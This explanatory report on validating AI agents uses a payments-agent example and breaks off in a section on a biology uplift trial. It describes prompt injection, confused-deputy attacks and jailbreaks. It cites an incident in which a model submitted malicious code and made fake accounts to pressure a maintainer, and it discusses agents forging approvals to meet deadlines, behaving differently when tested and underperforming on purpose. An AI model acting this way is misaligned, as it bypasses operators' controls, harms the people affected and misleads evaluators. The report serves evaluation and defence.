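# How malicious actors and AI agents that act against their operators complicate AI validation

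## What the two risks are, and what validation means

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it is fit for a stated use under the conditions of that use. A bank that wants an AI system to answer customers' letters needs this evidence before using it, and new evidence whenever the system or its surroundings change. Validation has become harder since organisations began to use agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Two risks account for much of the difficulty. The first is that malicious actors, meaning people or groups who deliberately misuse an AI system or manipulate it to cause harm, search for weaknesses that testers missed. The second is that agents sometimes break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to.

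Suppose a company connects an agent to its accounts mailbox and its payment system. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and pays them. Its only restriction is that a person must approve any payment above €5,000 to a bank account the company has not paid before. Then €18,400 goes to such an account, and the payment record shows an approval that no person gave.

A dishonest employee may have requested the payment. He registered a sham supplier, submitted an invoice and told the agent that the finance director had approved it by telephone. Or an outsider may have sent an email with hidden text telling the agent to treat the new account as approved. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads to make the agent serve the attacker. In the third version, nobody told the agent to break the rule. Its goal was to clear all overdue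 invoices by the end of the week, the approver was on holiday, and the agent had the technical permission to fill in the approval field, so it did. Even if the invoice was genuine, the payment is wrongful because the agent bypassed the one check the company had put in place.

The payment log looks the same each time. It shows that an agent with valid credentials recorded an approval and paid. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, describes a similar problem. In its invented scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because every action runs under a trusted identity, the audit log appears legitimate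 and the company notices late. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning that someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

The developer trained the model and made it available. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or services. The operator is whoever sets the agent's task and limits in a given run. This is the deployer in daily use, the developer in a test before release, and the evaluator in an outside evaluation. Developers and deployers both add safeguards, which are training, filters and access limits meant to prevent harmful use or harmful actions. If the dishonest employee finds an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, that input is a jailbreak.

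### Validation and verification

Verification is narrower than validation and means checking that a system meets its written specification. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups validation with specification, as work on the system's purpose. It places verification after design and building, as the check that the system works as specified.

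The payments agent could pass verification and still be unfit for its job. Suppose the specification requires it to match invoices with orders and to ask for approval above the limit. Testers give it 500 legitimate invoices, and it meets the specification on every one. But nobody wrote down that an employee's word doesn't count as approval, or that the agent must not fill in the approval field itself, and no test covered either rule. The fault lies partly in the agent and partly in the specification, which left out what everyone in the accounts office took for granted.

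Ordinary software validation relies on a specification, which gives each test a right answer. A programmer can usually write one, since a payroll program has a limited set of inputs and a rule for each. People use agents for tasks that are hard to specify this fully. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners count the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from earlier systems built on language models. They give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because updates force restarts. This is called specification gaming, where an agent does well by the measure its designers chose but not in the way they intended. A test that scores only uptime would reward it.

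The other assumption is that the system will keep behaving as it did when tested. A tester who runs a conventional program twice on the same input expects the same output, and a result holds until someone changes the code or its environment. AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Participants raised this problem at a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Passing a test on one invoice is therefore weak evidence that the system will handle the next one correctly.

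Test results can also go out of date. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, lists occasions for retesting. Some are changes to the product, including a model update, a new tool such as web search, or fine-tuning (further training for a particular field). Others happen outside it. If somebody publishes a new way around safeguards, earlier test results become less reliable even though the system hasn't changed. Conventional software has the same problem when a researcher discloses a new vulnerability, but the supplier can usually fix the faulty code and test the repair. A language model has no single line of code that contains the rule about approvals.

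NIST's report on the workshop similarly concludes that incident-response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which quotes that passage, adds that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. A company could block every route an outsider might use to reach its payments agent and be no safer from the third version of the story.

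### How evaluators and developers name the risks

Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, mostly sort risks by the kind of harm. UK AISI's early list had four areas of testing. Misuse covered the help a model could give someone planning harm, especially with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Autonomous systems covered whether models could carry out sequences of actions as agents in ways that might limit human oversight. The other two areas were the models' safeguards and their effects on individuals and society, such as the manipulation of people's beliefs.

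Much of this testing measures capability, meaning what a model could do if a determined person used it or if it had a set of tools, rather than what it will do in one company's accounts office. The institute wanted its tests to follow specific pathways to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the test prompts should reflect an inexperienced person's knowledge. The institute also thought the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

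*UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the six domains of the institute's later research agenda. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science (research skills that can serve good or bad ends) concern people who use a model to do harm. Human influence covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and societal resilience covers the effects of widespread use on economies and institutions. The autonomous systems domain includes both systems that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight and misuse that escalates out of control, so the institute's domains do not fully separate the two risks.

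UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given. The institute had a practical reason to define the term, because in one of its own cyber tests Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI describes the related problem of control as how people can oversee and restrain a system even if it is somewhat misaligned.

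Loss of control is a much larger event than a rogue payment. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities each developer tests for, commonly list loss of control alongside cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons. Some also list manipulation.

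The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the research, covers similar topics. A third-party index of the report, AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has separate entries for cyber operations, biological and chemical risks, the reliability of agents, and loss of control. The most useful point for a deployer is in the entry on agents: people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm when an agent works alone, and current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that high-stakes settings require. The report also covers abuse closer to everyday life, such as deepfake pornography, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

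A company with a payments agent will seldom need to test whether the underlying model could help make a pathogen, which is work for developers and government institutes. These lists rest on a division by cause, between harm that a person directs and harm that nobody directs, and the company has to apply that division to the invoices its agent handles.

### What counts as a control incident

US agencies have now written that division into a definition. NSA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* jointly with NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. NSA lists the document's date as 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence in general, not machines that outthink people. A recent executive order told agencies to use that term,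 or SI, in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The document consists mainly of ten voluntary practices, but its definitions may be adopted more widely than the practices themselves.

The lawyer Frances Green sets out the definition of an "SI control incident" in the National Law Review. One or more agents must take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions must compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator meant to fix the scope of the task or keep humans in oversight. The policies may be implicit, so the definition can cover the payments agent approving its own payments, even though the company never wrote down that it must not. The definition gives no threshold for "significant", and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a €40 payment qualifies. Green lists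 unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the improper operation of physical machinery among the agencies' own examples.

A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent had tried to fill in the approval field and the payment system had blocked it, the attempt would have been a near-miss.

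The agencies define an "uninstructed" action as one that the agent was not directed to take by its operator or by "any adversarial source", a phrase reported by both Green and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. So when a prompt injection makes the agent pay, the agencies treat the payment as instructed. They do the same with a model that someone has intentionally backdoored, that is, altered to behave harmfully when a chosen trigger appears. By the same reasoning, the dishonest employee's request is also an instruction. Of the three versions of the payment, only the one with the holiday and the Friday deadline is a control incident, because only that payment was uninstructed.

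According to the National Law Review, the reasoning starts from the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions, but the definition of a control incident singles out cases in which the agent departed from its mandate. The distinction is sensible because the two need different investigations, and little could be learned about either from a combined count. After a prompt injection, investigators look for an attacker and for the channel that let the text in. When an agent has acted without instructions, there is no attacker to find, so they have to examine its goal, its permissions and the model's training.

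In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, calls the exclusion of injections and backdoors a blind spot. He complains more broadly that the agencies wrote for the few laboratories that train and test highly capable agents, while tens of thousands of enterprises use what those laboratories build. He has a product to sell to those enterprises, but his objection is sound regardless. On Friday evening, the company that lost €18,400 does not know whether anyone instructed the agent to act as it did, and it may need days to find out. In either case, it must stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and look for other payments.

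The agencies can fairly defend their narrow definition. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA describes the intended readers as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly agents that are not yet public and run with reduced safeguards. Green adds that the practices can also apply to deployers. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response, and MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Under that plan, separate guidance would cover what the narrow definition leaves out. But deployers already have agents at work, and the second part is only a possibility.

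Deployers also have a practical reason to read the definition closely, since Green expects it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Under the agencies' wording, a supplier that promises to notify its customers of every "SI control incident" would owe them no notice of a successful prompt injection. The definition works well for sorting events by cause after an investigation, but it is too narrow to determine what a deployer tests or insures against.

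### Four causes and what to vary in a test

A deployer has to test for accidents as well as the two risks. It helps to divide what malicious actors do into misuse, where the person instructing the agent intends the harm, and manipulation, where someone else intends it and reaches the agent through the content it reads or the components it is built from.

| Cause | Who intends the harm | How the €18,400 leaves | What a tester must vary |
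|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody | The agent misreads a supplier's account number or an old approval | Ordinary inputs: poor scans, ambiguous requests, conflicting records |
| Misuse | The user | An employee asks the agent to pay his sham supplier | Who asks, how they disguise the request, how long they persist |
| Manipulation | A third party | Hidden text in an email tells the agent to treat the account as approved | Whatever the agent reads, and the origin of its model and tools |
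| Uninstructed action | No person | The agent fills in the approval field to meet its deadline | Goals, deadlines, obstacles, permissions and the shortcuts within reach |

The first and last rows are the hardest to tell apart. Nobody directs an agent to misread a number, so a harmful misreading that breaches a limit might satisfy the agencies' definition. The table classifies errors in carrying out the task as accidents, and steps outside the task as uninstructed actions. Neither label requires a view on what, if anything, the agent wanted.

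Other schemes divide the risks differently. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, has two columns, unintentional and intentional, and puts "unauthorized decisions" in the first, beside user error and drifting data. That is accurate as far as human intention goes, but it could mislead a tester, because more and messier invoices will expose a misreading, while the shortcut appears only if the approver is away and the approval field is open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead group agents' shortcuts, deceptive conduct and malicious exploitation together as "behaviour risks". This works well enough for someone who has to limit the damage, since tight permissions help against all of them.

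The usual way to test for misuse and manipulation is red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. Testers often report the results as an attack success rate, and readers need to know whether that rate is per attempt or per task. Suppose a red team attacks 100 payment tasks ten times each and succeeds exactly once on 30 of them. Its success rate is 3% per attempt (30 of 1,000) and 30% per task (30 of 100). The per-task rate matters more if a real attacker can also try ten times, for example by sending ten emails.

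The results of tests for uninstructed action can also depend on signs that a test is under way. The Australian guidance warns that agents may alter their behaviour during evaluations. A model's ability to recognise that it is probably in a test is called evaluation awareness, and because of it a tester may have to vary how artificial the mailbox looks.

Real events can also belong to more than one row. An attacker might inject an email telling the agent only that a supplier will stop deliveries unless it is paid today. The agent might then forge an approval for the payment without being instructed to. Testers who examined hostile emails in one exercise and deadlines in another would miss that payment.

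## What a clean test result can and cannot prove

Suppose the company gives its payments agent 3,000 test invoices, and the agent never pays without a required approval. It could still have a fault that appears on one invoice in 5,000, and a test of this size would more likely than not miss it. A clean record can rule out high failure rates, and elementary probability gives the lowest rate it can rule out.

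Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a single trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the resulting sample sizes: 29 clean trials put the limit below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%.

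The company's 3,000 clean invoices therefore give an upper limit of 0.1% on the agent's failure rate, because an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would produce such a record at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. The limit is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. At the limit, the agent would fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and if each failure cost €18,400, the company would lose €18.4 million.

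Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research laboratory, calculates how often a flawed system would pass a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and a 12% chance on 2,100 prompts. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the system still has a 37% chance of a clean result on 10,000 prompts.

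Clean results can still be strong evidence about common failures, but they are weaker evidence about rare ones. Suppose a tester has one of two systems and doesn't know which. The worse one fails twice as often as the other. If their failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds that the tester has the worse system by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run divides those odds by only about 1.3.

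### What counts as a trial

The calculation holds only if the 3,000 invoices are independent trials. Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate variants of each, and an agent that handles one variant correctly will tend to handle the others correctly too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 120 templates, 25 variants of each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 invoices then count as about 880 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough approximation, but positive correlation certainly makes a misleading clean result more likely.

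Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, shows how counting prompts instead of responses can obscure a result. The card reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, which Kaur converts into a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the testers had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

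The trials must also resemble the work. If all 3,000 test invoices are in English and a fifth of the real ones are in Polish, the limit applies only to English invoices. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, however, while the benchmarks were meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

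### Attackers try again and choose their inputs

A careless supplier sends an ambiguous invoice once. An attacker whose email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A red team that makes 300 unsuccessful attempts has shown only that the success rate per attempt is probably below 1%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts could still be more likely than not to succeed. To limit that attacker's chance of success to 1%, the company would need a success rate per attempt of about 0.01%, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

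Many attacks need several steps to succeed, so what a clean test result can prove depends on whether a failed attempt erases the attacker's earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the difference for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task in stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. In its example, the agent fails all ten trials at each of four stages, and the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps the stages it has completed, they support it for only 10.

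The accounts office is closer to the second case, because once the dishonest employee has registered his sham supplier, it stays in the system and he can concentrate on obtaining an approval. The mathematics also requires that the chance of success at each stage be no higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this.

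The formula for repeated attempts treats p as fixed, but an attacker can often raise it. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every hostile email has a 1% chance of working, or that one email in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds the email that works can reuse it and succeed every time, or sell it.

An average over ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how an agent will handle attacks. A test on ordinary email weights each kind of message by how often it arrives, whereas an attacker looks for the message most likely to succeed, however rare it is. For example, a certain phrase might always make the agent skip a required approval but appear by accident in only one in ten million ordinary emails. A test on a million ordinary emails would miss it about nine times out of ten, and an average that included it would barely change, but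 an attacker who knows the phrase could trigger the failure with one email.

Red teaming is more informative because the testers search too. But an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial in Kaur's accounting, because the messages are not independent. A second trial needs a fresh start, with a different person or random seed. If five independent campaigns all fail, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the chance that a sixth would succeed.

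A failed red-team campaign can be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts if such campaigns usually succeed against weak systems and fail against sound ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of systems with an unacceptable weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure cuts the odds of an unacceptable weakness by a factor of nine, and a fixed benchmark aimed at a 1-in-1,000 harm would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match it. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore does not show that a red team is good at finding the weaknesses that matter. Evaluators can learn more by first running the campaign against a system they know to be weak, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish the result of such a check.

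### When the system recognises a test

All these calculations suppose that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Evaluation awareness undermines this even when the test invoices are perfect copies of real ones in every respect that matters to the company. Say that a model treats a share q of test runs as tests, fails at rate a in those runs and fails at rate b in the rest. The failure rate that the tester observes is the weighted average

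qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests (q = 0.9), never fails when it thinks it is being tested (a = 0), and fails 5% of the time when it thinks the work is real (b = 5%). The tester will measure a failure rate of 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will fail 5% of the time in use, ten times the measured rate. If it mistakes a fifth of its real work for tests, it will fail 4% of the time in use.

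More trials do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, not the rate on real tasks. At q = 0.999, with a and b unchanged, the observed rate would be 0.005%. A run of 3,000 trials would then have about an 86% chance of showing no failures, in which case the company would report a failure rate of at most 0.1% for an agent that fails on one real task in twenty.

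A tester who knew q, the share of tests the model recognises, could correct for it. If the observed failure rate is 0.5% and the model never fails in tests it recognises, then b, its failure rate in the other tests, is 0.5% divided by 1 − q. That gives 5% if q is 0.9 and 10% if q is 0.95, and measuring q that closely is difficult. Developers can count how often a model states that it is in a test, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's silence is no evidence that it has not recognised one. The formula is also a simplification, since a model may recognise crude scenarios more often than realistic ones and change its behaviour in only some of those it recognises. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in use.

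### Why capability tests give lower bounds

Tests of a model's capabilities prove more when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a test server can break into that kind of server, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given poor tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best the model can do.

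GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of programming error, in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Project Naptime then gave it new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The model itself had not changed, so the 5% score had greatly understated what it could do.

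Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that tests could in principle settle whether people can misuse an existing model. The evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They might be if they, unlike the attackers, had versions of the model without safety training or could train it further for the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It is also easier to gain over amateurs than over a state with its own specialists.

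A clean test result does not prove that an agent won't act harmfully on its own. The agent may have abilities that evaluators failed to draw out, or it may have deliberately underperformed in the test. Evaluators can set traps in which an agent appears able to do harm unobserved. These traps can reveal bad behaviour, but they cannot prove that an agent is reliable, because an agent that does no harm may have recognised the trap.

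Their conclusion that a failure to find a capability provides no strong evidence of its absence is too broad for many practical cases. If an elicitation method has worked on several models known to have an ability, its failure on a similar model is some evidence that the model lacks that ability, and Kaur's arithmetic can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. The argument is much harder to rebut when the model is more capable than any on which evaluators have checked their methods, or when it may underperform deliberately. A company can avoid part of the problem by assuming that the payments agent can use every permission it holds, including permission to fill in the approval field, whether or not a test has shown it doing so.

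The GPT-4 Turbo result also illustrates why an agent should be retested after it gets a new model version or a new tool. After an update, the company has 3,000 clean trials of the old version and none of the new one, so it can apply the old limit to the new version only by assuming that the update did not affect approvals. An agent given a tool to search old email, for example, may find a past approval and attach it to a new payment.

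The data change too, even if the company leaves everything else alone. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it. The cause is uncertain because the models' standing instructions also changed during those months. Still, a company that retests only when its supplier announces a new version could miss changes this large.

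### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a company expects a million tasks but can run only 1,000 tests, and none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 failures. The company can improve on this estimate by recording more than a pass or a fail for each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 500 samples, and the forecast uses these small probabilities.

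The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each query, Jones and colleagues convert the elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. If the same line holds beyond the test set, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected highest score by the same amount.

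Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a failure 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. If p is the probability of failure, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces it by a third of its current value, so the worst query in 10,000 should fail about 4.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A tester who had seen no failure rate above 1% would therefore have reason to expect higher rates over a larger number of queries.

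To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated large pools of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Still, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so the worst misses probably involved very small probabilities.

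Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is not the same as the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete responses, the forecasts were 75% accurate in predicting whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though how a model answers such questions may differ from how it acts as an agent.

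Jones and colleagues' method uses a small sample of tests to forecast a model's behaviour over a large workload. It assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked its forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, which just covers a step from 1,000 tests to a million tasks but not a step to a billion. The method also cannot correct for evaluation awareness, because a line fitted to a model's behaviour in tests it recognises predicts only its behaviour in more tests it recognises.

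Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. Researchers draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight them by how likely the original model was to produce them. For a given query, this can estimate a harm probability near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Direct testing would need about 30,000 samples with no harmful responses to set an upper limit at that level. But creating the unsafe version requires altering the model's internal activity, which a deployer that rents access to a model usually cannot do.

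Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach and made the test resemble real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst, for a form of cheating on tasks, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

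In a test on GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model. But for the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat that assumption in eight. Deployers most need a forecast when rates change. A company could do something similar by replaying last year's supplier email to an updated agent, with the payment system disconnected, but it would learn little about the rarest failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation loses precision as events become very rare, and last year's email would contain few of the attacks the company will face next year.

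### Certification in other fields

An engineer might object that this standard is too high. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand skilled people with a stated set of tools, without proving that they are impossible to open. The owner then installs an alarm that should bring guards before that time runs out. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes. Kaur draws the same lesson from medicine, where regulators responded to disasters such as thalidomide by requiring trials large enough to support the claims based on them.

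No test can prove that an agent is secure, but a company can test whether an outsider who sends 100 emails has less than a stated chance of obtaining a payment. A certificate should make only this kind of limited claim. The company can also limit the number of attempts. If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, stopping the attacker after five emails instead of 100 cuts the chance of a payment from 63% to about 5%, provided that the attacker cannot return under another address.

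The comparison is weaker where it depends on stable attacks and known failure rates. An attacker can copy a successful prompt injection with almost no effort and try it on every company that runs the same model, whereas a burglar must break into each safe separately. Nuclear engineers trace how individual failures combine into an accident, but Ziosi and colleagues report that similar modelling for frontier AI is at an early stage and, for some risks, has little or no historical data to draw on.

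Combined safeguards are particularly hard to assess. Suppose the payments agent obeys 1% of hostile emails, and a separate monitor misses 1% of the resulting payments. If the two failures are independent, one hostile email in 10,000 gets past both. *R-BED* requires evidence for that assumption. Without it, the chance that both safeguards fail can be anything from zero to the smaller of their two failure rates. Here that upper limit is 1%, a hundred times the figure for independent safeguards. It is realistic if the company built the monitor on the same model as the agent, since wording that works on one may well work on the other, and an attacker will look for such wording.

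*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) compares an attacker who waits until after certification to the defeat devices in cars that met emissions limits only during tests. It shows that no finite test can rule out such a change in behavior. Continued checks during use can catch the change, so they are more important for a certified agent than for a certified safe.

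Engineers in several industries present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now write safety cases for particular risks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the method developed around mature technical systems and could create false confidence where hazards are numerous, poorly defined or unknown. A payments agent with a short list of permitted actions suits a safety case better than a general-purpose model open to the public, because the company can at least list the ways the agent could send money out.

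Established safety practice also ranks protective measures, with inherently safe design above guards and guards above warnings. This part of the comparison transfers well. If the company moves the approval field to a system that rejects the agent's credentials, it no longer has to estimate how often the agent would forge an approval. Instead, it has to test an ordinary access rule that it can specify fully. An attacker would then need to deceive the human approver or break into the payment system, and companies had to guard against both before they used agents.

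## Experiments with human attackers

A dishonest employee might use AI to learn how to commit a fraud he could not manage alone. He might also persuade a payments agent to bypass its safeguards. Or an outsider might take over the agent through an email, without the employee's involvement. Researchers study these possibilities with different experiments, and a good result in one experiment is weak evidence about the other possibilities.

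An uplift study tests whether a model gives malicious users a dangerous ability by comparing what people achieve with the model to what a similar group achieves without it. Experimenters may switch the safeguards off to measure what the model can contribute. They keep the safeguards on to test whether users can defeat them, varying what the user types and counting how often the model does something it should refuse. In a hijacking test, the user is honest, and experimenters vary the text in an email, file or web page that the agent reads during its work. They count how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

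A model that refuses every dangerous request from its user might still follow instructions in a hostile email. A model with weak safeguards might know little that would help a criminal.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical skills that people could misuse. These tests measure the model's answers, which a beginner in a laboratory may be unable to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory that measured what beginners could do.

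Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

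Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. With only nine successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

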